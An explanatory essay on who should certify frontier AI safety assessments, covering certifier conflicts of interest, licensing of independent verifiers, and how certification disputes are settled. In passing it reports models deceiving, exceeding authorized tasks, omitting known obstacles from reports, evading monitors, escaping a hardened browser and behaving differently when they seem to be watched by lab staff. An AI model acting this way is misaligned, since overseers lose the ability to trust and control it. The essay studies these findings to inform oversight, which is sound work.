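# Who should certify frontier AI safety assessments, and how certification disputes are resolved

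## What is certified, and what people dispute

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic train these models, test them for dangerous abilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon or breaking into protected computers, and then decide whether to release them. In 2026, companies still mostly judged the safety of their own frontier models. Certification adds a formal statement, by an identified body, that the tests, the rules behind them or the company's conduct meet a stated standard. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) argues that AI systems get less rigorous outside scrutiny than consumer products or company accounts do.

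Laws usually define "frontier" AI by the computing power used in training. Brundage and colleagues define it by capability, counting a system as frontier if it performs no more than a year behind the best on a broad set of general tests. They prefer this definition because capability bears more directly on risk. The threshold therefore keeps moving, and an unchanged model can drop out of the frontier class.

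Each developer writes a safety framework, which sets out how it will test its models, which risk thresholds matter and which safeguards each threshold requires. A safety assessment is a documented judgment, with its evidence, on whether a model's risks stay within those limits. "Evaluation" is a broader term for any measurement or analysis of a model or the organization that runs it. In an audit, a qualified party systematically examines an organization's records, technology and claims to assure others that the claims are accurate or that the organization meets a standard. An audit may end in a certificate or in findings without a verdict. Under licensing, a government decides who may certify, and a private body that holds such a licence is often called an independent verification organization.

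### Three things a certifier can vouch for

"This model is certified" says very little until someone adds what the certifier vouched for. There are three candidates:

- compliance: the developer followed its own safety framework;
- adequacy: the framework and its safeguards are good enough, even if the developer followed them to the letter;
- a threshold finding: this particular model falls below this particular level of risk.

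A hypothetical developer, Corvid, has a framework that requires it to put 300 multiple-choice questions about dangerous pathogens to every new model. If the model scores under 70%, Corvid may release it without special safeguards. Corvid's new model, Rook, scores 61%, and Corvid releases it. An auditor who checks compliance reads the logs, confirms the score and signs off.

Suppose Rook is mediocre at recalling facts about pathogens but very good at working out, from a written account, why a laboratory procedure failed. An amateur would need that help most, and none of the 300 questions tests for it. So Rook passes on compliance but fails on adequacy. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of frontier developers, raises the same concern about real tests, because a quiz on pathogens may measure general knowledge of microbiology rather than the ability to make a weapon. Nobody in this example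 will know whether Rook is dangerous until someone tests its laboratory help directly.

Conversely, if Corvid had an excellent framework but had skipped its test altogether for a harmless model, it would have failed on compliance without endangering anyone.

Compliance is probably the easiest of these claims to check, since the developer has already written down what it promised. *Third-Party Compliance Reviews for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* proposes that an independent party check compliance. It predicts that such reviews would make companies follow their frameworks more closely, but would also cost money and pose some risk to information security and reputation. Closer compliance seems a real benefit, but the public can learn about danger from a compliance certificate only to the extent that someone has separately vouched for the framework.

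Threshold findings can also be ambiguous. According to the Frontier Model Forum, developers typically first ask whether a model crosses a capability threshold. If it does, they add safeguards and ask whether the remaining risk is acceptable. A model can therefore cross the threshold and still pose an acceptable risk with its safeguards in place. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 have the same underlying weights (the numbers that training produces) but different safeguards, so a certificate for "the model" would have to specify the configuration. It would also need to expire. Brundage and colleagues warn that a sound audit conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks as the developer changes the system, and they want findings to lapse automatically once their key assumptions fail.

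### The chain from standard to review

Every certification scheme has the same six parts. Someone writes the standard, someone gathers evidence, and someone judges that evidence against the standard. Someone then issues a certificate recording the verdict and its scope. The certificate's legal effect may be permission to release a model, protection in a lawsuit, or nothing. If a party objects to the verdict, someone can review it.

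A designer can give each link to a different body. When a developer certifies itself, nearly all of them stay in one building:

| Link | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | Its own Preparedness Framework | Its own Responsible Scaling Policy and Frontier Compliance Framework |
| Evidence | Its own tests, plus work by outside experts and testers | Mostly in-house tests, plus outside evaluators whom it engages |
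| Judgment | An internal advisory group recommends; company leadership decides | The company's Responsible Scaling Officer decides |
| Certificate | A system card (a published account of a model's tests and risks) and a safety overview | A system card, alongside regular Risk Reports |
| Legal effect | No licence: the company takes its own decision to launch | No licence: the company takes its own decision to launch |
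| Review | A committee of the board oversees the decisions | The company revisits its analysis in later reports and system cards |

Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the Safety Advisory Group, a panel of the company's own leaders, makes recommendations that OpenAI's leadership may approve or reject. The board's Safety and Security Committee provides oversight. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, a November 2026 post, says more loosely that determinations "may be reviewed" with the advisory group. That could be careless drafting in a summary rather than a change in the rule, but a certifier checking compliance would need to know whether the rule had changed.

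Outsiders take part in this arrangement almost entirely by contributing evidence, which does not give them the power to decide what that evidence shows. They may rerun the developer's tests, try their own methods or provide expertise that the developer lacks. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5 and Fable 5 describes outside evaluators' input as contributing to the company's risk determinations and launch decisions.

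### How developers judged their own models in 2026

OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* distinguishes High capability, which could amplify existing routes to severe harm, from Critical capability, which could open new ones. Under the framework, a model is Critical for hacking if, with no human help, it can find previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems and build working attacks on them. A model is also Critical if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target when given only a broad goal.

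On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out the Critical level for its coming model Astra, and it paused the internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security controls. *Path to Astra* (2026) names GPT-6 Astra as the first model that the company places at Critical, a decision it had reached by 1 September. The evidence included a perfect score on ExploitBench, a public test of turning known flaws into working attacks. Because those flaws might have been in Astra's training data, OpenAI built a second test from 20 more recent ones, and during it Astra found and used two previously unknown flaws. In expert-led trials, Astra also broke out of a hardened browser and ran commands on the underlying computer.

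A model rated Critical can still be released, but it must have safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, during development as well as at launch. OpenAI judged that its safeguards did so, and released Astra two days later. This judgment is much harder to check than the capability finding. In OpenAI's tests of attempts to talk the model into forbidden hacking help, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, against 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Refusal is only one of several layers of protection, so the remaining 8.5% is not a rate of successful attacks. Still, an outsider cannot tell from the word "sufficiently" what refusal rate would have been too low. To its credit, OpenAI also published evidence against its judgment. Its *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra could sometimes evade the company's monitors when testers instructed it to try.

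In June, Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5 does not cross CB-2, its threshold for novel chemical or biological weapons, but called this "a much less clear and obvious judgment than with previous models". A shortage of experts is now the main barrier to developing such weapons, and a model reaches CB-2 if it can stand in for those experts. Anthropic added that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. It treats the model as having reached the lower threshold, CB-1, which covers models that significantly help people with basic technical training make and use known chemical or biological weapons.

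The strongest evidence for the opposite verdict came from a harmless exercise that stood in for weapons work. Six biologists with doctorates, each paired with an expert in using language models, had 16 hours to design a defence against an imaginary engineered crop disease. Three of the biologists were specialists in plant disease and three were generalists. Two of the three generalist pairs beat all the specialist pairs on scientific quality and feasibility. Graders estimated that the same work would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI. Six pairs is too small a sample to support a verdict on its own, however, and Anthropic also found the model weak at open-ended invention and at recovering from critical errors. In September, Anthropic kept its verdict for the next model, Mythos 5.1, but held it "with some uncertainty".

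Developers' own safety assessments do not always favour release. In late September OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October, though no outside body forced it to. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that internal tests had found more deceptive behaviour than in the model's predecessor and a tendency to go beyond authorized tasks without checking back. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that the model "didn't quite meet the bar".

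OpenAI's decision to withhold GPT-6.1 shows that a company judging its own models sometimes rules against itself, at some commercial cost. It is weaker evidence of what such a company does when few people are watching, because OpenAI was then under heavy scrutiny over a run of security incidents. The delay was also short. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra nearly two months later. According to the new model's system card, which the blogger thezvi quotes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the model was more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work. That resembles one of the faults that had held back GPT-6.1. Because the card compares GPT-6.2 with GPT-6 rather than GPT-6.1, the new model may well be a clear improvement on the one OpenAI withheld. To tell whether GPT-6.2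 met the same standard or OpenAI lowered it, an outsider would need the written standard and both models' results.

### Four kinds of dispute

A dispute about a certificate may concern the facts, the standard, what the certifier is allowed to see and publish, or the certifier itself.

One dispute over facts concerns whether GPT-6 Astra oversteps its authorization more often than GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI reported that Astra was far more likely than Sol to stay within its authorized scope. In one test with decoy targets, Sol went after the decoys in 56% of trials and Astra never did. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that the UK AI Security Institute, a government testing body, found Astra more likely than Sol to carry out unauthorized supply-chain attacks (attacks that reach a victim through software it relies on) in simulations. Both findings can be true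 because the two teams set different tasks, but a customer who wants to know which model oversteps more often gets two opposite answers.

Rerunning the tests may not settle a dispute over results. The Frontier Model Forum notes that a faithful rerun may need a near-identical version of the model and full records of the original procedure, and that models' answers vary by chance anyway. Researchers at Transluce, a nonprofit AI lab, also found that frontier models adapt their behaviour to the person they appear to be talking to, and answer more cautiously when that person seems to work at an AI lab, as Krywko reports in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* The effects were small on average, but two honest testers could still get different results from the same model because of who they appear to be.

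Testing cannot settle a dispute over the standard. A critic could accept every number from Anthropic's crop-disease exercise and still hold that Mythos 5 crosses CB-2. Anthropic reasons that the model does not replace "most forms of world-class human expertise", but allows that it may now do so in a few areas. The threshold refers to the expertise that is the main barrier to novel weapons, so whether a few areas are enough depends on which areas they are and who gets to interpret the wording. The dispute over Rook's 300 questions is also about the standard, but there the critic objects to the rule itself rather than to an interpretation of it.

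Disputes over access and redaction start before there is any verdict to contest. On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed placing outside evaluators inside frontier companies, with access comparable to that of the company's own risk teams and a right to publish. Anthropic would keep the right to redact material that is security-sensitive, legally privileged or proprietary, but could not remove a finding merely for being unfavourable. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, told Krywko that reserving any such right undermines the evaluation from the start. That seems too strong, since publishing a full account of how to defeat a model's safeguards would itself be dangerous. Lilian Edwards, an emerita professor of law at Newcastle University, raises a more troubling point. She expects redaction to be a political and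 commercial question, not a technical one. If she is right, a rule about permitted reasons protects little unless someone other than the developer can see the redacted passage and judge the reason for it. Chiodo also says that an auditor with a million documents but no access to staff can get nothing done.

Finally, people may accept the facts, the standard and the access but distrust the certifier. Chiodo argues that an audit team must match the development team role for role, because it can't audit a job that none of its members understands. He and Edwards both fear that evaluators who share an office and Friday drinks with the staff will stop criticizing them. Competence and independence are hard to combine, since the people who best understand how a frontier company works have often worked at one. Brundage and colleagues would require auditors to disclose their financial ties and to wait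 out a cooling-off period when they move between a developer and an audit firm. They also propose an accreditation programme for auditors, overseen by a body that could withdraw accreditation, which would let people take a complaint about a certifier to someone other than that certifier.

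## Finding where a certifier would be judging its own outcome

The usual complaint about a certifier is that it has an interest in its own verdict. The legal maxim against this is *nemo iudex in sua causa* (no one should be judge in their own cause), a version of which appears in Justinian's Code, a Roman collection of laws. In the leading English precedent, Bonham's Case of 1610, a college of physicians claimed the power to fine or imprison anyone who practised medicine without its licence. Chief Justice Coke objected that this made its officers judges, ministers and parties at the same time. The college apparently kept part of the fines too, as the Harvard law professor Adrian Vermeule notes in *Contra Nemo Iudex in Sua Causa* (2012).

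The philosopher Thomas Hobbes gave two reasons for the rule. People seek their own benefit, so they are likely to judge their own disputes wrongly. And even a perfectly fair person should not judge their own dispute, because the other side would have an equal claim to be the judge. US law also guards against the appearance of bias by requiring a federal judge to step aside whenever their impartiality "might reasonably be questioned". In *Administrative Law Values III*, the legal scholar Paul Daly distinguishes impartiality, which is how a tribunal approaches a case, from independence, which is the structure that protects its impartiality and lets the public see it. Appearances probably matter even more for a certifier than for a court, because a court's judgment binds even people who think it biased, while a certificate that nobody believes is useless, even if correct, unless a law gives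 it some force.

The US Supreme Court has extended the maxim to certificates. In *Gutierrez de Martinez v. Lamagno* (1995), the Attorney General could certify that a federal employee being sued had acted within the scope of the job, which would have made the employee immune. The Court saw the Attorney General as judging her own cause, although at most she would have been favouring other federal employees. Vermeule calls that description "highly strained". If a shared employer is enough to disqualify someone, hardly any certifier of frontier AI will be eligible.

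### What impartiality costs

Vermeule thinks the maxim that no one should judge their own case is a half-truth. American legislators set their own pay, federal judges decide lawsuits about judges' salaries, and agencies rule on cases they brought under rules they wrote. Sometimes no impartial judge is available, because whoever has the final say also rules on the limits of their own power. In other cases an impartial judge exists but is too expensive or lacks expertise, since the people who know most about a question tend to have a stake in it. Handing a decision to an outsider can also give the outsider leverage over the body it judges. People with a stake in the outcome also have a reason to act, which a neutral party may lack.

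In *Withrow v. Larkin* (1975), the Supreme Court considered a state medical board that investigated doctors, brought charges against them and then judged those charges. This is close to the arrangement Coke objected to. The Court allowed it, reasoning that a ban would invalidate too many procedures that worked well. Vermeule therefore thinks that before ruling out a body because it would judge its own outcome, one must always ask whether anyone else could do the job and whether the benefits of switching would outweigh the drawbacks.

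A frontier AI developer knows most about its own model, which is a reason to leave the judgment with the developer, but some of that advantage is just access. METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, spent part of 2026 studying how much AI was speeding up AI research at Anthropic. Anthropic supplied internal data over about 11 weeks, including benchmark scores for unreleased models, and let METR interview its researchers. METR concluded that Anthropic's models were improving roughly twice as fast as a year earlier. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces a statement by Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, who wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. This is one case, and the developer had invited the assessors in, but it suggests that competent outsiders can learn a good deal of what the developer knows if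 the developer lets them.

Outsiders cannot easily match a developer's speed. When OpenAI could not rule out that Astra was Critical for hacking, it paused some of its own work without waiting for anyone's report. Vermeule's point about willingness to act is strong here, but it only supports leaving the developer free to stop. The same commercial drive pushes a company towards release, so a developer is unlikely to be too timid in approving its own model. A scheme could therefore let the developer rule against itself at any time and require an outsider only for a favourable verdict.

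Differences in public scrutiny are another reason to be wary of applying Vermeule's examples to AI. Legislators may set their own pay partly because voters can see the figure. At the Philadelphia Convention, Roger Sherman even feared they would set it too low. Frontier AI assessments have much less of this protection. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, so the public can do little to check the published conclusions.

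### A checklist of conflicts

A designer can put five questions to any proposed certifier:

1. Does anyone who shapes the verdict gain or lose by it?
2. Would the certifier be reviewing its own earlier advice or certificate?
3. Have its staff worked for the developer, or might they soon?
4. If the certifier is a government, does it also promote, buy or compete with the models?
5. Do the developer's own models do any of the grading?

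As Responsible Scaling Officer, McCandlish judges Anthropic's models, but he also has a stake in the result. He is a co-founder, and presumably a shareholder, of the company, which in November 2026 was about to sell shares to the public. One of Anthropic's thresholds concerns "dramatic acceleration" of AI research. Thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes Ajeya Cotra of METR, who thought from reading her colleagues' report that Anthropic had already crossed it. McCandlish promised that Anthropic would publish its own view within weeks. He openly agreed that AI was speeding up the company's research, and nothing shows that his stake affects his judgment, but outsiders cannot tell how much of his eventual verdict will rest on the evidence.

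METR has a smaller stake of its own. It lives on donations and takes no payment for its assessments, but NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* reports that the companies it works with give it access to their models and free usage. An assessor that depends on a developer's goodwill for its next look inside has something to lose by offending it, even if no money changes hands. (Where the developer also picks and pays the certifier, as AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* objects, the stake is plainer still.)

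It is harder to notice when a certifier is reviewing its own advice, because this looks like diligence. In May, METR (2026) published a review of the part of Anthropic's February risk report that dealt with automated research, and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. METR thought a staff survey that Anthropic relied on was weak evidence because of its sample size and how its questions were framed. METR also wrote a second version that took into account changes it expected Anthropic to make. Once a developer has revised a draft in response to a reviewer's comments, the reviewer is partly judging its own advice. METR seems to have avoided favoring the revisions for this reason. Its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* still objects that the argument overlooks a large speed-up in research before AI can do all of it, and an appendix explains how the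 two versions differ.

Corvid, the imaginary developer whose 300-question pathogen quiz missed its model's main strength, illustrates the problem of staff moving between developers and certifiers. Suppose the engineer who wrote the quiz joins Corvid's certifier and a year later has to judge whether it is adequate. She understands the quiz better than anyone else there but is also the least likely to notice what it leaves out. A colleague who hopes to work at Corvid next year has a different reason to be lenient. The cooling-off period that Brundage and colleagues propose would do more to counter the colleague's incentive than the engineer's pride in her quiz.

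Governments avoid most of these problems but have other conflicts of interest. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill that Representative Jay Obernolte introduced in July, would have the Department of Commerce license independent verification organizations (IVOs) to assess the largest developers. Commerce's job is also to promote American business. Under the bill, a risk is acceptable if the model's anticipated benefits outweigh it, so a department that wants the industry to grow has a reason to favour assessors who estimate benefits generously. The bill's definition of catastrophic risk also excludes risks from the federal government's own lawful activity, so the government would not be judged on its lawful use of a model it buys. A state with its own frontier model would have the opposite bias towards a foreign rival, because it would gain from a slow or hostile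 assessment.

### When the developer's model does the grading

In September 2026 Anthropic published an R&D Automation Index, which measures the share of its AI research that its own model, Claude, carries out. Anthropic reported that Claude "leads" 26% of the work, meaning it does most of a task from a general instruction while a human supervises. According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from internal work records, Slack messages and other documents. Claude then researched how staff and AI had carried out each task, and a separate Claude model rated the task's level of automation on a six-step scale.

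The index is a public disclosure and does not certify anything. But Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* assigns the monitoring of such metrics to the outside evaluators Amodei proposed, so they will have to decide whether to trust Claude's ratings. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that the company has acknowledged the risk of using AI to evaluate AI-generated work.

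It is unclear whether a self-serving error would make the figure too high or too low. A high figure might impress investors and would support the case Anthropic's chief executive has made for slowing the industry down, while a low one would make the company look more in control of its models. Claude may also make mistakes that serve nobody's interest, and a second Claude model may well share them. Shared mistakes are most dangerous in a test for deception, because a training flaw that led the assessed model to hide something might also have led its grader to overlook it.

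People can check Claude's ratings by grading a sample. Suppose they re-rate 300 tasks at random and agree with Claude on 270. The agreement rate for all 15,000 would then probably lie within about 3.5 percentage points of 90%. The 30 disagreements would barely change the 26% if they went both ways equally, but if all 30 were tasks that Claude wrongly credited to itself, and every task counted equally, the true figure would be nearer 16%.

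This only works if the people go back to the original records. Claude also did the research on each task, so a checker who read Claude's account before rating it would inherit any mistake in the account. Brundage and colleagues suggest that AI could summarize or analyse material too sensitive for an auditor to see directly. That may be a sensible way to protect secrets, but if the developer supplies the AI, the auditor has to rely on the company's own product to learn what the material contains. A rival developer's model would probably have different blind spots, but using it would mean sending Anthropic's internal records to a competitor, unless the evaluators could run the model on machines the competitor does not control.

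### Does the old certificate still hold?

When a model changes, or people learn something new about it, somebody has to decide whether its certificate is still valid. The body that issued the certificate is the natural choice because it knows the model and could answer within days, but it would also be deciding whether to announce that its own assurance had failed.

The law on judges gives only limited guidance on whether a certifier can review its own certificate. In *Liteky v. United States*, the Supreme Court held that opinions a judge forms while hearing a case do not generally count as bias, because the judge acquired them properly. A certifier that has studied a model for six months has also acquired its opinions properly. But *Liteky* protects a judge who continues with a case, and a certifier reviewing an old certificate is closer to a judge hearing an appeal against her own judgment.

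The FRONTIER Act gives this job to the original IVO. If the IVO determines that its earlier favourable finding is no longer valid, it has seven days to send a supplemental report to the government and the developer. It must do the same if the fixes it recommended would no longer be adequate, or if something the developer told the government has become untrue. The developer then has seven days to tell the IVO what it will do, and the IVO has seven more days to give a signed opinion on whether that is enough. If the IVO finds an imminent catastrophic risk, it must refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours.

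The first seven days start when the IVO makes its determination, so an IVO that has worrying evidence but hasn't reached a conclusion is not yet late. The phrase "no longer valid" fits a model that has become more dangerous since the assessment, but an IVO that missed the danger during the assessment could also use it to present its own mistake as a change in circumstances.

Under a separate provision, the government must revoke an IVO's licence if models that the IVO verified fail to reach the acceptable level of safety, or have failed to in the past. The IVO can keep its licence only by showing that it had identified the failure in a report and recommended adequate corrections, and that the failure occurred because the developer didn't make those corrections rather than because of any deficiency in the IVO's own work.

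Suppose an IVO approves Corvid's model Rook in March, and in June one of the IVO's testers finds that Rook can guide an amateur through a failed laboratory procedure, an ability it had all along. If the IVO files a supplemental report, it will have identified the failure, but it will also have admitted in writing that its own test was deficient. It could then no longer defend the test as adequate, and its honest report would be the best evidence for revoking its licence.

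An IVO can also lose its licence for staying silent, since failing to report breaches its duties, but only if somebody finds out. Suppose an IVO that reports its own error has a 60% chance of losing its licence, and there is a 20% chance that anyone else would discover the error. Even if discovery always led to revocation, the IVO would be a third as likely to lose its licence by staying silent. Lawsuits would do little to change this, because the bill makes licensed IVOs immune from claims over catastrophic harm, except for death or serious injury caused by their wilful misconduct. Professional conscience may well lead IVOs to report anyway in many cases, but a scheme should not rely on it so heavily.

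Read literally, the defence also fails to protect a blameless IVO whose client cooperates. Suppose Rook gains a dangerous new ability after March through no fault of the IVO's, and Corvid fixes the problem as soon as the IVO reports it. The IVO could not use the defence, because the lapse did not result from Corvid refusing to act. It seems unlikely that the drafters intended this, and the detailed regulations could perhaps prevent it.

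Before anything goes wrong, the same provision gives an IVO a reason to warn of everything. An IVO that lists 200 possible deficiencies, with a correction for each, has a good chance of including the one that later matters. Corvid could not fix all 200, so the IVO could blame whatever happened on one that Corvid left unfixed. This tactic is limited because the corrections must be adequate, the IVO has only seven days to judge the developer's response to them, and it would look strange to list 200 weaknesses and still find the risk acceptable. But a list of 40 items, of which 5 matter, would attract little notice, and readers would have trouble finding the 5.

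Padding a report also makes it easier for the IVO to stay silent when the tester's discovery comes in, because the IVO can tell itself that item 143 already covered "possible gaps in biological testing" and that there is nothing new to report.

Both temptations would weaken if the law treated a promptly reported error more leniently than a hidden one, and if reports had to rank deficiencies by seriousness, with credit only for the most serious. Leniency could let a careless IVO keep its licence by repeatedly reporting its own errors, so the number of forgiven errors would need a limit.

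### Choosing a remedy

Disclosure is the easiest remedy. The FRONTIER Act would require IVOs to report where their money comes from and check their own staff for ties to the industry, and Congress's auditors would report every year on IVOs' independence. The IVO's lead assessor would also have to sign a statement that the IVO has no conflicts of interest. Readers would learn more from a list of its actual ties, because a yes-or-no statement lets the IVO judge whether its own ties matter. Even full disclosure doesn't remove the conflict. A reader who learns that METR gets free model usage from developers still has to guess how much to discount its findings, if at all.

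Recusal removes the conflicted person or body along with their knowledge, and in a small field it may soon leave nobody to do the work. Courts handle this problem with the rule of necessity, which Bayer (2007), in *The Rule of Necessity*, summarizes by quoting an earlier case: "where all are disqualified, none are disqualified". Vermeule is sceptical and suggests that a case that can't proceed without a biased judge should perhaps not proceed at all. For a frontier model, Vermeule's answer is incomplete until the scheme specifies whether an unassessed model may be released. If it may, a developer could disqualify every competent assessor by giving each a small contract, then launch without a certificate.

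Separating functions within a certifier lets it keep its expertise. US law requires this separation in many federal agencies, where the staff who investigate a case may not decide it, though the agency's heads are exempt. A certifier could likewise have one team recommend fixes and another judge whether they worked, but the second team would have to learn the system from scratch. Separation can address an engineer's attachment to her own quiz, but not the certifier's interest in keeping its licence, which both teams would share. A cheaper change would be to alter the voting rule, much as the Philadelphia Convention required a two-thirds vote to expel a member of Congress. Keeping an old certificate in force would require a unanimous panel, so any one senior assessor could suspend it. This would guard against complacency but cause more false alarms.

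Only a second body would address the certifier's stake in its own reputation. The FRONTIER Act would let the government order a fresh assessment at any time to "reproduce or validate" earlier findings. It does not require a different IVO to do the work, and for a disputed certificate it probably should. A rival has its own interest, however, since it may win clients by finding fault, and each extra body with access to a developer's secrets increases the risk of a leak. Delay is a larger problem. If a new body needs anything like METR's 11 weeks, the scheme must either leave a doubtful certificate in force during that time or suspend it, which would harm the developer even when the doubts prove unfounded.

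## Choosing the certifying body

Six kinds of body could plausibly certify frontier AI safety assessments: a committee of the developer's own board, a private auditor, a licensed independent verification organization (IVO), a government institute, a public university centre and an international body. The designer of a certification scheme can compare them by how well they understand the models, how much unpublished information they can see, what they can force a developer to do, and what they stand to gain or lose from the verdict.

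| Body | Expertise | Access to non-public information | Power to compel | Stake in the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Board committee | Mostly borrowed from staff | Everything, if it asks | Can halt a release itself | High, since directors serve the company |
| Private auditor | Varies, and the best are few | Whatever the contract allows | None beyond refusing to sign | Wants the developer to hire it again |
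| Licensed IVO | A government vets it first | Whatever the licensing law grants | Can report the developer to the government | Wants clients and wants to keep its licence |
| Government institute | Strong on cyberattacks and weapons | By agreement in the US and UK, by law in the EU | None in the US and UK, fines in the EU | Depends on what the government wants from the industry |
| Public university centre | Strong on research methods, short of computing power | What companies disclose | None | No clients, but may want industry grants |
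| International body | Would have to recruit or borrow it | What member states allow | Only through its members | Rivalry between members |

### The board and the hired auditor

A board committee can question any employee and stop a release the same afternoon, which no outsider can do without the backing of a court or regulator. Developers show their support for this arrangement mainly by using it, as OpenAI does with its Safety and Security Committee, which oversees the company's release decisions. Directors also risk being sued if they neglect safety. In 2021 a Delaware court let Boeing's shareholders sue its directors after two fatal crashes of the 737 MAX airliner, partly because the board had no committee responsible for aircraft safety.

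But that lawsuit concerned the money the crashes cost the company, and a board that protects its shareholders well may still accept risks that fall on everybody else. Directors also depend on what staff tell them. If Corvid's staff report that Rook passed its pathogen quiz, few directors would think to ask whether the quiz had the right questions. It makes sense to give a board committee a veto, but its approval should not count as certification.

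A private auditor can bring expertise that directors lack, and it has less to lose from an unfavorable finding. But it has only the access its contract grants, and if it objects to what it finds, it can only refuse to sign. The developer may then hire a more lenient auditor, unless the scheme's appointment rules prevent it.

### The case for a market in verifiers

Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar and economist, has argued for years that governments should regulate AI through licensed private firms. She and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, call this "regulatory markets". The government sets a goal, such as a maximum level of risk, and licenses private regulators whose methods seem able to achieve it. Each AI company must hire one of these regulators. The regulators compete on price and quality, while the government checks their results and revokes the licences of those that fail. Hadfield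 and Clark reason that governments cannot hire enough experts or rewrite rules fast enough, whereas private firms can pay market salaries and change their tests quickly.

Dean Ball, a policy analyst who worked on AI in the Trump White House in 2025, has proposed a voluntary version. Licensed private bodies would set standards and certify developers, and a developer that opted in would gain protection from some lawsuits. Because Ball's scheme is not mandatory like Hadfield and Clark's, a developer that expected to fail could stay out and accept the legal risk.

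The nonprofit Fathom developed the IVO model and promotes it to legislators across the United States. When the FRONTIER Act appeared in July, Fathom (2026) praised it for setting one public standard without writing any testing method into law. Its chief executive, Andrew Freedman, wants competing verifiers "who are accountable for real-world outcomes", and the government would revoke a verifier's licence if its work proved unreliable in practice.

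This argument works well where failures are common enough to count. If private firms certified self-driving cars, a government could compare crash rates within a year and drop the worst firm. Catastrophes are too rare for that. Suppose a careful IVO approves models that each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a catastrophe in a given year, while a careless one approves models with a 1 in 100 chance. If each IVO covers five models at a time for ten years, the careful one has about a 95% chance of seeing no catastrophes, and the careless one still has about a 60% chance. A government that waited for outcomes would learn that an IVO was careless only after a catastrophe.

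A government could instead track more frequent events, such as lesser incidents that an IVO should have foreseen. It could also give every IVO the same model with a dangerous ability built in, and see which ones find it. This test would give results within weeks, but only for dangers the government had thought of. Either way, the licensing authority would need testers nearly as good as the ones it licenses, which would remove some of the saving that Hadfield and Clark hope for.

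Licensed verifiers could also be captured, meaning that they come to serve the industry they regulate. Very few companies develop AI on the largest scale, so an IVO that lost one client might lose a third of its income. The most lenient verifier may then win the most business. Hadfield and Clark recognize this danger and rely on government oversight to contain it. The FRONTIER Act would have Congress's auditors report each year on how many IVOs hold licences and whether they can meet demand. These reports would at least show whether there were enough verifiers for one to lose its licence. If five developers depended on only two IVOs, revoking one licence could halt the whole scheme.

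Competition also assumes that buyers or governments can recognize a good assessment. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) argues that outside assessment could reduce conflicts of interest and bring in a wider range of expertise. But it also warns that evaluations that reliably measure what assessors intend are still very difficult to build, and that people disagree about which risks matter most. An IVO could therefore compete on presentation for a long time before anyone noticed that its tests measured the wrong thing.

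### Governments, universities and an international body

A government institute does not depend on developers for revenue, and it can use classified information about weapons and cyberattacks that private firms may not see. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Department of Commerce, and the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) both test frontier models. UK AISI's unfavourable finding about GPT-6 Astra shows that a government institute will publish results that are unwelcome to the developer.

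However, both institutes rely on developers' cooperation, because neither can order a company to hand over a model or delay a release. Like METR, they have to stay on good terms with developers, though their government backing means they can survive without developers' goodwill. They may also face political pressure. CAISI shares the Commerce Department's interest in the industry's growth, and a change of minister can change an institute's priorities within weeks.

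Public university centres avoid that to some extent, and they have no licence or clients to lose. Their researchers are used to publishing their methods and having others criticise them. New York's state testing centre at Binghamton University is limited to what companies disclose. It could probe a released model and check whether a developer's published reasoning makes sense, but it could not examine what the developer left unpublished, which an honest certifier would most want to see.

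An international body might reassure countries that distrust each other's certifiers. A French customer has little reason to rely on an American institute's approval of an American model, and even less to rely on a Chinese institute's approval of a Chinese one. The usual comparison is the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors can enter nuclear sites under agreements that states have signed. In 2023, Robert Trager and colleagues proposed a more modest international organization that would certify countries instead of companies, by checking whether each country's regulation met an agreed minimum. Members would restrict trade in AI-related goods with countries that failed.

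This would leave the technical work with national certifiers and need fewer international experts. It would also give countries a reason to join, since they would lose trade by staying out. But the members would vote on each other's certificates, so a large country could probably keep its own certificate by threatening to leave. No such organization exists for frontier AI, so a designer who needs a certificate next year will need another option.

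### What the laws provide

The EU has given a public authority the widest powers. Under its AI Act, the European Commission's AI Office supervises general-purpose AI models. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand documents, evaluate models itself and fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The strictest duties apply to models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes for any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. The AI Office does not certify these models or approve them before release.

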